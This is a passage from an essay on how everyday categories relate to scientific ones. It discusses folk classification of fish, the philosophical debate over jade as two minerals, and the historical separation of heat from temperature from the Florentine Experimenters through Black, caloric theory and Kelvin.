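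The disagreement turned out to be small. Soares replied that he had written the thread partly as a joke and largely agreed with Davis. But when watching a documentary about the sea, he still saw little use for a word that covers lungfish and lampreys and excludes sea turtles. Davis accepts "fish" in the broad sense of water animals, which dictionaries already list, and objects only to abolishing the narrow sense. The broad sense is good enough for a child pointing at the sea, but the narrow one is a better guide when an animal's insides might matter, as they would to a vet.

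### Where folk and scientific groups agree

Fish is an unusually broad folk category, and narrower ones tend to agree much better with science. The anthropologist Scott Atran finds that people everywhere sort living things into ranks. He calls very broad groups such as bird, fish and tree "life forms", and the groups below them, such as robin, shark and oak, "generic species". He compared the species that biologists recognise with the basic mammal names used by the Itzaj Maya and by students in rural Michigan. Of the 42 Itzaj names, 36 corresponded to a single biological species, as did 30 of the 40 Michigan names.

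The agreement arises because members of different species that live in the same area usually look different and do not interbreed, so anyone who lives among them can see the gaps between them. The larger branches of the evolutionary tree formed over stretches of time and space that nobody can observe. The agreement is probably closest for mammals, which are large and conspicuous. Among insects and other invertebrates, a single folk name can cover a whole family or more.

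People also seem to know which of their categories they can trust. Atran and his colleagues told 12 Itzaj and 21 people from Michigan that all members of some group had a property, such as susceptibility to an invented disease, and asked whether all members of a larger group would have it too. For example, they might be told that all black vultures could catch the disease, and asked whether all other vultures, or all other birds, could catch it. Both the Itzaj and the Americans were fairly willing to generalise to a generic species, such as vultures, but much less willing to generalise to a life form, such as birds. The Americans did this even though many of them could not have told a beech from an elm. In another study, American students on a nature walk had no name but "tree" for 75 percent of the tree species they saw. If people already draw few biological conclusions from something being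 a fish, they lose little when biologists stop recognising fish as a group.

Folk groupings above the level of species can still mislead people. Both the Itzaj and the Michigan students grouped the opossum with skunks and porcupines, which it resembles. But the opossum is a marsupial, more distantly related to the other local mammals than any of them are to each other. The students were less willing to extend a property to all mammals when told that skunks and opossums shared it than when told that skunks and coyotes did. They should have been more willing, because a property shared by distant relatives is more likely to be widespread. Once they learned how distantly related the opossum was, they readily corrected both the grouping and the conclusion.

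Atran compared folk classifications with different kinds of scientific classification, and the scientific ones based strictly on descent matched least well. But he notes that when naturalists reclassified bats and whales, they moved existing kinds from one large group to another, and people went on recognising bats and whales as before. Even "whale" is not quite a biologist's category. Most people use the word only for the larger members of the order that includes dolphins, though a sperm whale is more closely related to a dolphin than to a blue whale.

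## Why is jade one category if it is two minerals?

Jade is a tough, often green stone that people have carved for thousands of years, above all in China. In 1863 the French chemist Alexis Damour showed that the name covered two substances with different compositions. Mineralogists have distinguished them ever since, but jewellers and their customers still call both jade. The dispute over fish is about which way of grouping animals matters, whereas everyone can agree on what jade stones are made of and still ask why one word covers both kinds. Philosophers have argued about the case since the 1970s because it tests the idea that a word like "water" or "gold" refers to whatever has the same hidden structure as the samples people use it for.

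### Nephrite and jadeite

The two substances are nephrite and jadeite. Both are silicates, which are built from silicon and oxygen, but they contain different metals. Barnes (2018), in *Understanding Chinese jade in a world context*, compares them:

| | Nephrite | Jadeite |
|---|---|---|
| Formula | Ca₂(Mg,Fe)₅Si₈O₂₂(OH)₂ | NaAlSi₂O₆ |
| Main metals | calcium, magnesium, iron | sodium, aluminium |
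| Density (g/cm³) | 2.9 to 3.01 | 3.3 to 3.6 |
| Hardness (Mohs scale) | 6 to 6.5 | 6 to 7 |
| Texture | silky, with matted fibres | blocky, without fibres |

Calling jade "two minerals" is a simplification. Jadeite is a mineral, and the rock it forms is called jadeitite, but nephrite is a rock made of the minerals tremolite and actinolite. The (Mg,Fe)₅ in nephrite's formula means that magnesium and iron share five places in different proportions, so its composition varies. Even the scientific definition of nephrite depends on texture as well as chemistry. A piece of tremolite has the right formula, but it is nephrite only if its fibres are felted together.

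The density ranges don't overlap, so a jeweller with a good balance can usually tell the stones apart. They are more alike to a carver, who can chip quartz into shape but has to grind either kind of jade slowly with abrasives, even though quartz is harder. Barnes thinks this labour added to jade's value, until only the elite could afford it. So someone who hears that a stone is jade can infer that it is hard to break and slow to work, but not which metals it contains.

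### How the stones came to share a name

People in north-eastern China were making nephrite earrings by about 6000 BC. Scholars disagree about whether *yu*, the Chinese word usually translated as "jade", ever meant nephrite alone. Barnes writes that it traditionally meant beautiful stones worth making into ornaments and ritual objects. The Beijing geologist Wen Guang, whom she cites, held that it originally applied only to tremolite and that later speakers broadened it until it was meaningless. He and a colleague, Jing Zhichun, analysed 268 Neolithic objects that archaeologists had recorded as jade and found that 204 (76 percent) were nephrite. The rest included 21 other kinds of rock and mineral. This suggests that early carvers preferred nephrite, but it doesn't show what they called it, because modern archaeologists supplied the labels.

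Small amounts of Burmese jadeite reached China from about the thirteenth century, but merchants imported it on a commercial scale only after 1784. Lotus Gemology's *From Baoshi to Fei Cui* (2026) traces its Chinese names. Between about 1475 and 1644 writers used some ten, several of which classed it as a variety of *yu*, such as *lüyu*, or green *yu*. In 1719 the historian Ni Tui listed it among precious stones such as tourmaline and diamond and called it *fei cui*, which also refers to kingfisher feathers. The name remained in use. By the late eighteenth century the best *fei cui* cost more than nephrite, and the scholar Ji Yun remarked that its price far exceeded that of "the genuine jade".

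Modern Chinese still has no exact equivalent of the English word. According to Liu, Hughes and colleagues (2025), in *Broken Bangle*, *yu* covers nephrite and *fei cui* but also agate, lapis lazuli, turquoise and many other carving stones. Speakers count *fei cui* as a kind of *yu* but usually refer to it by its own name. (The book has sponsors in the jade trade, and its authors want gemmologists to replace "jadeite" with "fei cui", partly because "jadeite" is the name of a mineral and the gem is a rock.)

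The English word has a different origin, which Hughes, Leelawatanasuk and colleagues trace in *Chinese Jade* (2012), drawing on an article by the philosopher Ian Hacking. In the sixteenth century the Spanish found people in Mexico and Central America treasuring a green stone. They called it *piedra de ijade*, or stone of the flank, because people used it to treat pains in the side and lower back. The French shortened this to *jade*. The Latin version, *lapis nephriticus*, referred to the kidneys and became "nephrite".

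The American stone was jadeite, but by the nineteenth century Europeans were using both names for nephrite. Damour analysed some in 1846 and found that it belonged to the amphibole group of minerals. In 1860 British and French troops looted the Summer Palace in Beijing, and many Chinese jade objects ended up in Europe. Damour found that the intensely green ones had a different composition, and in 1863 he named their mineral "jadeite", a new name for the substance that Europeans had first called jade.

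### Putnam and the hidden structure

Putnam, in *The Meaning of "Meaning"* (1975), gave the best-known argument that samples help to determine what a word refers to. He imagined a planet, Twin Earth, exactly like Earth except that its lakes and rivers contain a liquid whose chemical formula is not H2O but something complicated, which he shortened to XYZ. The liquid looks and tastes like water, quenches thirst, and is called "water". In 1750 nobody on either planet could have told the two liquids apart, so a speaker on Earth and his double on Twin Earth could have had exactly the same thoughts about "water". Yet Putnam held that the first referred to H2O and the second to XYZ, because each used the word for the liquid around him.

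On this account, people introduce "water" by pointing at samples, and the word then applies to anything that is the same liquid as most of those samples. Scientists may need centuries to find out what makes something the same liquid, and until they do, speakers can misapply the word without knowing it. Putnam considered a piece of metal that Archimedes could not have distinguished from gold but that modern chemists could. He thought Archimedes would have been wrong to call it gold and could have come to see this himself. If Archimedes had seen the metal melt and separate into two others, he would have had reason to doubt that it was gold, even before anyone explained the chemistry.

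Putnam's account allows for jade, which looks like a counterexample because the word applies to two hidden structures. If the samples around a speaker turn out to have more than one structure, the word covers them all. He wrote that if H2O and XYZ had both been plentiful on Earth, we would say that there were two kinds of water. If the samples share no structure, or have so many structures that structure doesn't matter, their superficial features decide what the word covers. He pointed out that some diseases have turned out to have a common cause, while others are only clusters of symptoms.

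Putnam got some of the facts about jade wrong. He wrote that the Chinese do not recognise a difference between the two stones, but by the time of Damour's analysis they had been calling one of them *fei cui* for over a century and paying different prices for it. He also wrote that the two structures produce the same textural qualities, whereas Barnes describes the textures as very different. These mistakes would not matter much if both stones had been among the original samples. But if *yu* had meant nephrite for thousands of years before jadeite arrived, then jadeite was like a shipment of XYZ, and on Putnam's account Chinese speakers were wrong to call it *yu*.

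### What ordinary speakers count as water

Putnam's account depends partly on what speakers intend, and he acknowledged that someone might dispute his factual claim about those intentions. Psychologists and philosophers have since asked ordinary speakers about them.

Barbara Malt found that people call sewer water "water" but don't call tea "water". This is no great problem for Putnam, because he allowed that impurities matter in some contexts and not in others. It also doesn't refute his main claim. All the liquids that her subjects called water contained H2O, so her experiments could not show whether people would call a liquid without H2O "water".

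Kevin Tobia, George Newman and Joshua Knobe tested that claim in *Water Is and Is Not H2O* (2020). In four experiments, they asked people about liquids like the one on Twin Earth, which have the familiar properties of water but a different underlying composition. Participants tended to say that such a liquid was water in one sense but not in another. Yes-or-no questions would not have revealed this, and might have made people look more committed to hidden structure than they were.

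Putnam allowed that a word can have more than one sense. He thought someone could call XYZ "water" when using it as water, and that whether tiger-like animals on Mars with a silicon chemistry were tigers would depend on the context. But he thought it "extremely deviant" to use "lemon" for anything that merely looks and tastes like a lemon. The experiments make it hard to believe that the equivalent use of "water" is so deviant. They suggest that ordinary people can use both standards and need not give up either.

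If people treat "jade" in the same way, they can agree with Damour that the stones differ and still call both jade. Ji Yun distinguished *fei cui* from "genuine jade" while other writers of his time called it *fei cui yu*, and neither usage has to be a mistake about the stones.

### Did anyone discover what jade was?

Philosophers in Putnam's tradition usually say that scientists discovered what water is and that whales are not fish. LaPorte, in *Natural Kinds and Conceptual Change*, argues that scientists generally decide such things. They discover facts about the samples, which often show that the old word could have referred to any of several kinds. The scientists then choose one, which slightly changes the word's meaning. LaPorte thinks that "Whales are mammals, not fish" became true in this way.

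Open texture is vagueness that stays hidden until a new case forces speakers to make a decision. As long as all the *yu* that carvers handled was nephrite, they had no need to ask whether the word meant that substance or any stone with its toughness and beauty. Jadeite had some of nephrite's properties but not others, so they had to choose. According to LaPorte's account, as Levy summarises it in a review of *Natural Kinds and Conceptual Change*, Chinese craftsmen knew nephrite intimately and saw at once that jadeite was different, but after some debate they extended the word to it anyway. LaPorte thinks they could just as correctly have refused.

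He argues that a sample usually belongs to many kinds at once, and that the people who named it may not have said enough to pick out one of them. He does not deny that samples help to fix what words refer to. When biologists name a species, they store a specimen and apply the name to whatever species it belongs to, even if they know little else about the animal. Nor does he claim that speakers can decide whatever they like. They could choose whether to count whales as fish, but they could not count them as rodents.

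Levy objects that the Chinese may have called jadeite "jade" only in the way that English speakers call koalas "bears", which nobody takes to show that "bear" has a meaning independent of biology. To rule out Levy's suggestion, we would need to know how much the distinction between the stones mattered to Chinese speakers. The records that Lotus Gemology collected are mixed. Ji Yun's remark about "genuine jade" fits the suggestion well. But writers had been classing Burmese stones as *yu* since about 1475, and Liu and colleagues say that *fei cui* definitely falls under *yu* today, whereas no zoologist would say that koalas are bears. If Barnes is right that *yu* always covered beautiful stones of many sorts, the case is a weak test of either view, because applying the word to one more stone required no change of meaning.

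The European history is a better test, and it is a problem for any theory on which the first samples fix a word's reference for good. The first stones that Europeans called jade were jadeite, so on such a theory Damour should have announced that nephrite was not jade. Hacking (2007), in *Putnam's Theory of Natural Kinds and Their Names Is Not the Same as Kripke's*, says that the full history of the word "verges on the bizarre". Saul Kripke, who developed a similar theory of names, remarked that a name can shift from one real thing to another, and Hacking sees the history of "jade" as an illustration of this. A theory of reference therefore has to take account of how people went on using a name as well as how they introduced it.

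Hacking also argues that critics often attack a combined "Kripke–Putnam theory" that Putnam did not hold. Putnam counted two samples as the same liquid if they agree in important physical properties, and he said that importance depends on our interests. Hacking's example is aqua regia, a mixture of nitric and hydrochloric acids that dissolves gold, which neither acid can do alone. Its exact proportions are not critical, and it has no single molecular structure. For an alchemist, two samples were the same liquid if both dissolved gold. Putnam also later rejected his claim that water must be H2O in every possible world.

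Hacking reads Putnam and LaPorte as closer than they seem, but they still disagree about whether a word's meaning was settled before chemists analyzed the samples. Putnam thinks speakers normally intend a word to apply to things with the same structure as their samples, so Archimedes could be wrong about a piece of metal by his own standards. LaPorte thinks speakers often have no intention that would decide the case. The experiments on water give LaPorte some support, because people who accept both answers don't seem to have settled on structure alone.

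In *Do we need two notions of natural kind to account for the history of "jade"?*, Longy (2018) argues that open texture does not solve the problem. If "jade" had become merely a convenient label for two different things, it should have stopped behaving like the name of a natural kind. She argues that it still behaves like one, and that the category remains useful in many inferences and explanations. She concludes that there are two sorts of natural kind, scientific ones like jadeite and common ones like jade, which must meet different demands.

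The gem market offers some evidence for this. Hughes and two colleagues bought eight white pebbles and a carving in Guangzhou that looked like nephrite. Laboratory tests identified the carving and two of the pebbles as nephrite, but others were glass, with a density of about 2.53, compared with 2.95 for the nephrite. They called the glass an imitation, however good it looked. So people who use the word "jade" care what a stone is made of and will defer to a laboratory about it, even though they accept more than one mineral. Inferences from the word about toughness and carving would also fail for the glass.

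The limits of common natural kinds are harder to define. A reviewer of LaPorte's book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews notes that "reinforced concrete beam" helps explain why many buildings stand up, but would be an odd category to call natural. So a category needs more than usefulness in explanation to count as a natural kind. Jade has a better claim than concrete beams because geological processes formed the stones and their properties. It is still a weaker category than nephrite or jadeite, because predicting a stone's density or composition requires knowing which of the two it is.

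### Topaz, ruby and diamond

Other stones show how differently a word can fare when people learn what it applies to:

| Everyday categories | What analysis showed | What happened to the words |
|---|---|---|
| Jade | Two different substances | One word still covers both |
| Topaz | Blue stones with the same structure as the yellow ones | The word spread to the blue stones |
| Ruby and sapphire | One mineral in different colours | Both words survived |
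| Diamond and charcoal | One element in different arrangements | Both words survived |

Levy reports that LaPorte contrasts "topaz" with "ruby". People first used "topaz" only for a yellow stone, but when they found blue stones with basically the same structure, they called those topaz too. They kept "ruby" for red stones, even though stones of other colours have the same structure. Ruby and sapphire are both corundum, a crystalline form of aluminium oxide. Traces of chromium make ruby red, and corundum of other colours is called sapphire.

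Diamond and charcoal are less of a problem for Putnam. The English chemist Smithson Tennant showed in 1797 that a burning diamond gives off as much carbon dioxide as the same weight of charcoal, so both consist of carbon. But Putnam thought that the arrangement of a substance's parts matters, as well as what they are. In a diamond each carbon atom bonds to four others in a regular lattice, while the atoms in charcoal are mostly disordered. This explains why diamond is hard and transparent and charcoal is black and crumbly. Someone who cares about hidden structure therefore has a good reason to keep the two categories separate.

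A defender of Putnam might give the same reply about rubies, arguing that chromium is part of their hidden structure. But then he would have to decide how large a difference in composition must be to count. Iron and magnesium replace each other in nephrite without turning it into something else, while a trace of chromium turns what would have been a sapphire into a ruby. Measuring the chromium in a stone does not settle whether to give it another name.

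One could object that gems are a poor guide to how science works. "Ruby" and "jade" are jewellers' words, and mineralogists use "corundum", "nephrite" and "jadeite" instead. Chemists also distinguish an element from the substances in which it occurs. Diamond, charcoal and carbon dioxide all contain carbon, and finding this out looks much more like a discovery than a decision about words. The objection is fair against anyone who draws conclusions about all chemical kinds from gems.

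Elements leave some room for decisions too, though less. Hacking quotes Putnam asking whether iron made of a single isotope, a variety of atom with a particular mass, is the same substance as ordinary iron, which is a mixture of isotopes. Putnam answered that it may depend on our interests. Geologists, for example, work out where rocks came from using the ratio of two helium isotopes, which varies as much as tenfold in rocks from the Earth's crust. They record the difference but still call both isotopes helium, because the isotopes behave almost identically in chemical reactions and the word is useful to every chemist.

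Interests are also a weak explanation of the gem words, because once we know how a word turned out, we can nearly always think of an interest that it serves. People who buy rubies want red stones, so a single word for all corundum would be too broad for them. People who carve jade want a tough stone that takes fine detail, and either mineral will do. But colour matters to people who buy topaz too, and that word still came to cover blue stones. The reviewer in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews takes LaPorte's cases to show that people follow no consistent policy in revising their words, and doubts that there is even a general tendency to make vague words more precise.

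The evidence limited what people could sensibly say. After 1863, nobody who understood Damour's analysis could claim that all jade had the same composition, and jewellers could not have made it so by agreeing that it was. But a chemist with a complete analysis of every stone in the table could not have worked out from it that "jade" would go on covering two substances and "ruby" only the red part of one. She would also have needed to know what carvers, dealers and buyers wanted the words for, and even then she might have been wrong about topaz.

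## How did heat and temperature come apart?

Philosophers use heat and temperature as a standard example of differentiation, the splitting of one concept into two. Nobody can set the two side by side, as Damour could with his two kinds of jade, because every warm object has a temperature and can give off heat. The Scottish chemist Joseph Black clearly distinguished them in about 1760, more than a century after people began using thermometers.

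Temperature is an intensive quantity, meaning it does not depend on how much material there is. Once a pan of soup is evenly warm, a spoonful has the same temperature as the whole pan. Because every part has the same temperature, temperature is a common example of a natural latent, a hidden variable that explains how the parts of a system depend on each other. Heat is extensive, so warming two litres of soup by ten degrees takes twice as much heat as warming one. In modern physics, heat is the energy that passes from a hotter body to a colder one because of their difference in temperature.

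*Conceptual Differences Between Children and Adults* (Carey, 1988) illustrates the difference between heat and temperature with two cups of water. If someone pours a cup at 80°F into a cup at 100°F, the amounts of heat add up, but the temperature of the mixture is 90°F, not 180°F. Everyday language still obscures this difference. The physicist Mark Zemansky, who taught thermodynamics from 1925 to 1966, blamed newspapers that wrote of "a heat of 90 degrees".

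### The Experimenters of Florence

The Accademia del Cimento was a small group of researchers who worked in Florence under the patronage of the Medici from 1657 to 1667. Carey describes the group, who called themselves the Experimenters, as the first to study heat systematically. They used sealed glass thermometers filled with alcohol. According to Museo Galileo's *Thermometric scales of the Accademia del Cimento*, their usual thermometer read 13.5 degrees in melting ice and about 40 in the summer sun. According to Fenby's *Heat* (1987), they also boiled lukewarm water in a vacuum, measured how solids expand, and weighed hot and cold objects to find out whether heat, which they took to be a substance, weighed anything.

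The historians Douglas McKie and Niels Heathcote claimed in 1935 that nobody before Black distinguished heat from temperature. Marianne Wiser and Susan Carey tested this claim in 1983 by studying how the Experimenters used the word "heat". Showing that the Experimenters used one word where we use two would not have been enough to confirm the claim. They might have had a concept of temperature and none of heat, or they might have had both concepts and wrongly believed that the two quantities always rise and fall together, so that they could have used either as a stand-in for the other.

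To rule out these explanations, Carey says, we have to look at how the Experimenters used the concept in their theory. Their "heat" had an intensity, as temperature does, but it could also produce effects in proportion to its strength, as an amount of heat does. They related a single variable, the "degree of heat", to effects such as expansion. We would now call this variable temperature in some contexts and an amount of heat in others. They never measured the two separately or asked how one depended on the other. This is weak evidence by itself that they had only one concept, since someone who was sure that two quantities always go together might not bother to check. The shifting use of "degree of heat" is harder to explain if they had two concepts.

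An experiment of 1667, which Fenby describes, shows how heat and temperature could be confused. The Experimenters wanted to find "the degree of heat that keeps tin melted", so they put melted tin into water and measured how far the water warmed. To us the question is about a temperature, but the method measures an amount of heat. Twice as much tin at the same temperature would have warmed the water nearly twice as much. They did a similar experiment with iron hot enough to ignite sulphur. Even with equal weights of the two metals, the comparison would have been unfair, because iron needs about twice as much heat as the same weight of tin to warm by the same amount.

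A translator who wrote "temperature" in the question and "heat" in the result would translate each sentence correctly but make the experiment look foolish. The text made sense to the people who wrote it because they thought they were measuring the same thing they had asked about. Carey, following the philosopher Thomas Kuhn, takes this kind of translation failure as a sign that two theories are incommensurable.

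The Experimenters could not discover their mistake from their thermometers, because a thermometer gives one number and they already had a name for what it measured. They came close to the idea of an amount of heat. When a thermometer in sunlight reached a steady reading, they explained that it was "getting just as much heat as is escaping". But they did not ask how much heat it took to raise the reading by one degree.

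People still confused heat with temperature after thermometers improved. Daniel Gabriel Fahrenheit began selling reliable mercury thermometers in 1717, and the Dutch chemist Herman Boerhaave worked with him. Boerhaave knew that objects left together in a room all come to the same thermometer reading, and he concluded that equal volumes of them contained equal quantities of heat. Pieter van Musschenbroek agreed, writing that a cubic foot of gold, of air or of feathers held the same amount of fire. According to Black's *Lectures on the Elements of Chemistry*, their only reason was that the thermometer showed the same degree in each.

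### Black's mixture of water and mercury

Black accepted that bodies in contact come to the same temperature, which he called the equilibrium of heat. He objected that Boerhaave had confused the quantity of heat in a body with its strength or intensity. To show that the two differ, Black used an experiment that Boerhaave had reported. In the 1720s, at Boerhaave's request, Fahrenheit had mixed water and mercury at different temperatures.

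Black explained the result with an example in which water at 100 degrees is mixed with an equal volume of mercury at 150. If the mercury were water, the mixture would settle halfway, at 125. According to Black it settles at 120, so the mercury has cooled by 30 degrees and the water has warmed by only 20.

Anyone who thinks that a degree on the thermometer is a unit of heat now has ten degrees to account for. Black assumed that no heat had been lost, so the water must have gained exactly what the mercury gave up. The same amount of heat therefore changes the temperature of mercury by 30 degrees and that of water by 20. Write *m* for the heat that warms the mercury by one degree and *w* for the heat that does the same for the water:

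30*m* = 20*w*, so *m*/*w* = 20/30 = 2/3

A given volume of mercury needs only two-thirds as much heat per degree as the same volume of water. Black said that mercury had less "capacity" for heat, and physicists still call this quantity heat capacity. If this ratio is right, mixing equal volumes of water at 150 degrees and mercury at 100 should give 130. Three measures of mercury should have the same heat capacity as two of water, so mixing them should give 125, whichever of the two starts at 150. Black gives both figures.

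For any ratio *r* of the mercury's capacity to the water's, the final temperature of the original mixture is (100 + 150*r*)/(1 + *r*). This lets us compare Black's account with the two views he rejected and with modern measurements:

| Heat needed by mercury, compared with an equal volume of water | Final temperature |
|---|---|
| 13 to 14 times as much, in proportion to its density | about 147 |
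| The same | 125 |
| Two-thirds as much (Black) | 120 |
| 0.45 times as much (modern values) | about 115.5 |

The modern ratio comes from figures on Classic Chemistry, a teaching website. Mercury has a density of 13.5 grams per millilitre and a specific heat, or heat capacity per gram, of 0.138 joules per degree Celsius, which multiply to 1.86 joules per millilitre per degree. The same calculation for water, 0.988 × 4.18, gives 4.13 joules, so the ratio of mercury to water is 0.45. The mixture should therefore settle at about 115.5 degrees, more than four degrees below Black's figure.

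Black's figure of 120 was "an example in numbers" based on Boerhaave's report that three measures of mercury had the effect of two of water, not a thermometer reading. On modern values, it would take nearly four and a half measures of mercury to match two of water. Black's argument still holds, because it requires only a result clearly different from 125 and from 147. Henry Cavendish, who was doing similar experiments in London in the mid-1760s, was much more accurate. He found that it took about 31 pounds of mercury to heat water as much as one pound of water did, and the modern figure is about 30.

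Black could also explain a puzzle that the Scottish doctor George Martine had published in 1740. Martine put equal volumes of water and mercury before a fire. Under the usual theory, the mercury should have taken 13 or 14 times as long to warm because it is so much denser. Instead, it warmed almost twice as fast. If the fire gave both liquids heat at the same rate, the mercury would warm faster because it needed less heat for the same rise in temperature.

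All of this evidence had been in print for at least twenty years by 1760. Boerhaave knew the mercury result but, as Black pointed out, drew a conclusion from it that the result contradicted. Boerhaave had no good way to describe what Fahrenheit had found because he lacked the idea of a quantity that the thermometer did not measure.

### Heat that does not warm

Black's work on melting showed that a single substance could take in a great deal of heat without any change in temperature. This ruled out treating temperature as a measure of heat with a different conversion rate for each substance, a view that was still compatible with his mixture experiments.

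Black realized that ice at its melting point needs a lot of heat to become water. The accepted view was that it needed only a little, but then a warm spring day would melt all the snow on a mountain within minutes and cause devastating floods. Snow actually takes weeks to melt. A thermometer gives the same reading in the runoff as in the snow, even though heat has been entering the snow all the time. Black called this heat latent, or hidden.

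In the 1760s, Black and his students measured the heat that ice absorbs as it melts, and Fenby describes their methods. They hung equal weights of ice and ice-cold water in a warm room. If the water warmed by 14°F an hour and the ice took ten hours to melt, the ice had absorbed enough heat to warm the same weight of water by 140 degrees. They also mixed ice with an equal weight of boiling water and got water at 50°F. The boiling water had cooled by 162 degrees, from 212 to 50, but the melted ice had warmed by only 18, from 32 to 50. The other 144 degrees' worth of heat had melted the ice. In a third test, which Black describes in his lectures, he put ice into an equal quantity of water at 176°F and got water just ready to freeze. The warm water had cooled to 32°F, which again gives 144 degrees. The average of 140 and 144 is within about two percent of the modern value.

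Freezing releases the heat that melting absorbs. Fahrenheit had found that still water could remain liquid several degrees below its freezing point. When someone shook the glass, part of the water froze at once and the thermometer rose to 32°F. On the old view, water freezes because it loses a little more heat, so freezing shouldn't warm it. Black's figures explain both the warming and why only some of the water froze. Water eight degrees below freezing needs eight degrees of heat to return to 32°F, and freezing about one-eighteenth of it would supply that heat.

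Black published none of this. His former pupil John Robison edited the lectures after Black's death, but Fenby warns that Robison had his own prejudices and that students' notes are a better guide to what Black taught. Notes containing the distinction between heat and temperature were circulating by 1767.

### Did the thermometer create the concept?

Norsen (2010), in *Scientific Cumulativity and Conceptual Change*, defends a careful version of the view that people got the concept of temperature from the thermometer. Temperature differs from how warm a thing feels. Metal and wood left outside on a winter night are equally cold, but the metal feels colder. Moving air also feels cooler than still air. No one could isolate temperature by touch from influences like material and air movement.

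People would seem to need the concept of temperature before they could build an instrument to measure it. Norsen answers that the first makers thought they were measuring felt warmth. This caused no trouble when they compared two glasses of water, but later readings conflicted with what they felt. In 1615 Galileo's friend Giovanfrancesco Sagredo reported that well water was warmer in summer than in winter, though it felt colder in summer. Norsen thinks people formed the concept of a purely thermal property by dealing with such conflicts.

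The way people wrote about thermometers suggests a much slower change. "Temperature" originally meant a mixture or balance, for instance of metals in an alloy or of hot and cold in the air. In the 1680s Robert Boyle wrote of a liquid's "Temperature as to Cold and Heat", whose last five words we would now find redundant. In 1753 the *Pennsylvania Gazette* reported that the liquor in a thermometer had risen thirty degrees, but did not say that the temperature had. By 1756 the French experimenter Jean-Antoine Nollet was writing of "a temperature of 12 degrees", and in 1785 the *Gazette* gave cheesemakers a proper temperature for adding rennet. People took well over a century after the thermometer's invention to use the word for what it measured, which is odd if the invention produced the concept.

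This evidence is not decisive, because people can have a concept before they have a settled word for it. Carey would not accept an argument from vocabulary alone about the Experimenters, and such an argument is no stronger here. But the usage does count against any simple account in which someone acquires a concept just by looking at a scale.

Much of the disagreement goes away if we separate two distinctions. Thermometers helped people tell temperature from felt warmth, as Sagredo's wells show, and Black credited the discovery that everything in a room reaches the same temperature entirely to them. They did not lead people to tell temperature from heat, and Norsen accepts that nobody drew this second distinction until Black. Sherry (2011) argues that only Black's work made it possible even to think of a thermometer as doing more than ranking things as hotter or colder. Until people could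 compare amounts of heat, they had little reason to think that the step from 10 to 20 degrees was equal to the step from 20 to 30. Brook Taylor, Black and others checked whether mercury thermometers had equal steps by mixing equal volumes of hot and cold water and seeing whether the reading was halfway between the two.

### Caloric

Distinguishing heat from temperature did not settle what heat was. Black was inclined to think it was a substance, but stressed that he could measure it without knowing what it was. The French chemist Antoine Lavoisier named the substance caloric and listed it beside oxygen in his table of elements. He thought steam was a compound of water and caloric, and that caloric combined in this way no longer affected a thermometer. In the winter of 1782–83, he and Pierre-Simon Laplace measured heat by the weight of ice it melted.

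The theory also helped to settle what cold was. The Experimenters had tested whether mirrors reflect the cold of ice as they reflect the heat of embers. Museo Galileo's *An experiment by the Accademia del Cimento* describes a later painting of the test. Experimenters found that a thermometer did fall when mirrors focused ice on it, which suggested that cold might be a substance too. The historian William Whewell credits the solution to Pierre Prevost of Geneva, who proposed in about 1790 that all bodies constantly radiate heat, and hotter ones radiate more. A thermometer facing ice cools because it radiates more heat than it receives. Heat and cold, which earlier writers had often treated as two opposed qualities, became larger and smaller amounts of one thing. This merging of concepts, or coalescence, happened alongside the split between heat and temperature. Carey finds a similar combination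 in children's ideas of weight and density.

People who distinguished heat from temperature could still relate them wrongly. Black's assistant William Irvine supposed that the total heat in a body was its capacity multiplied by its temperature above an absolute zero. Ice would then absorb heat on melting only because water had a larger capacity. If ice had nine-tenths of the capacity of water, for example, a latent heat of 140 degrees would put absolute zero 1,400 degrees below freezing. The chemist Johan Gadolin calculated a zero of about −1,400°F in this way. The true figure is about −460°F. Lavoisier and Laplace got five different estimates, but realised that an error of one part in forty in their measurements could account for the disagreement, so they could not refute Irvine.

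Caloric failed because heat is not conserved. In 1798 Benjamin Thompson, Count Rumford, reported that friction could produce heat apparently without limit. Supporters of caloric thought they could explain this, but in the 1840s James Joule made their position much harder to defend by measuring how much work it took to produce a given amount of heat. By stirring water mechanically, he found in 1847 that the work of lowering 775 pounds by one foot would warm a pound of water by 1°F (the modern figure is about 778). If work could become heat at a fixed rate, then the conserved quantity was energy, and heat was one way of transferring it.

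Physicists kept Black's capacities and latent heats, and his names for them, but gave up the idea that a body contains a definite amount of heat. Warming a gas over a flame can bring it to the same state as compressing it in an insulated cylinder, where no heat enters. It therefore makes no sense to ask how much heat the gas now holds. It does have a definite internal energy, which both heat and work can change. Physicists thus split Black's "quantity of heat" into two concepts, the energy in a body and the energy passing between bodies. When Carey speaks of the amount of heat in a cup of water, she is using the older concept. Fenby notes that much eighteenth-century writing on heat reads as modern if we replace "heat" with "energy".

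### Temperature without a thermometer

Temperature had an easier history. One problem was that it seemed to depend on what was in the thermometer. Mercury and alcohol expand differently, so two instruments that agree at the freezing and boiling points of water can disagree in between. William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, wanted a scale that did not depend on any particular substance. After an attempt in 1848 that still relied on the conservation of heat, he defined temperature in 1854 by means of an ideal engine, which takes in heat from a hot body, turns some of it into work and gives up the rest to a cold one. The ratio of the two temperatures is the ratio of the heat taken in to the heat given up:

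T(hot)/T(cold) = Q(in)/Q(out)

This scale defined temperature, which Black had to separate from heat, in terms of heat. An ideal engine running between boiling water (373 degrees on the scale) and melting ice (273) would release 732 joules to the ice for every 1,000 it took from the water, whether it used steam or air.

Two further definitions came from the theory that matter consists of moving particles. In a simple gas, temperature is proportional to the average kinetic energy of the molecules. This explains why a gas pushes harder on its container when it is hot, but it does not cover everything that has a temperature. Ludwig Boltzmann's work led to a more general definition. Entropy, S, measures the number of ways in which the particles of a body could be arranged without changing its overall state. Temperature measures how quickly entropy grows as the body gains energy, U:

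1/T = dS/dU

This explained why bodies in contact reach the same temperature, which Black had accepted from experience. Suppose one joule passes from a body at 400 kelvin to one at 300. The first loses 1/400 of a unit of entropy and the second gains 1/300, so the total rises. Energy keeps flowing this way because vastly more arrangements are possible after it has flowed than before, and the flow stops when the temperatures are equal.

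Norsen argues that the concept of temperature kept its identity through these changes as physicists learned more about the same property. He has a good case, because at each stage temperature ranked bodies from colder to hotter and was equal in bodies that had reached equilibrium. The case is harder to make for heat, which physicists first thought of as something a body contains.

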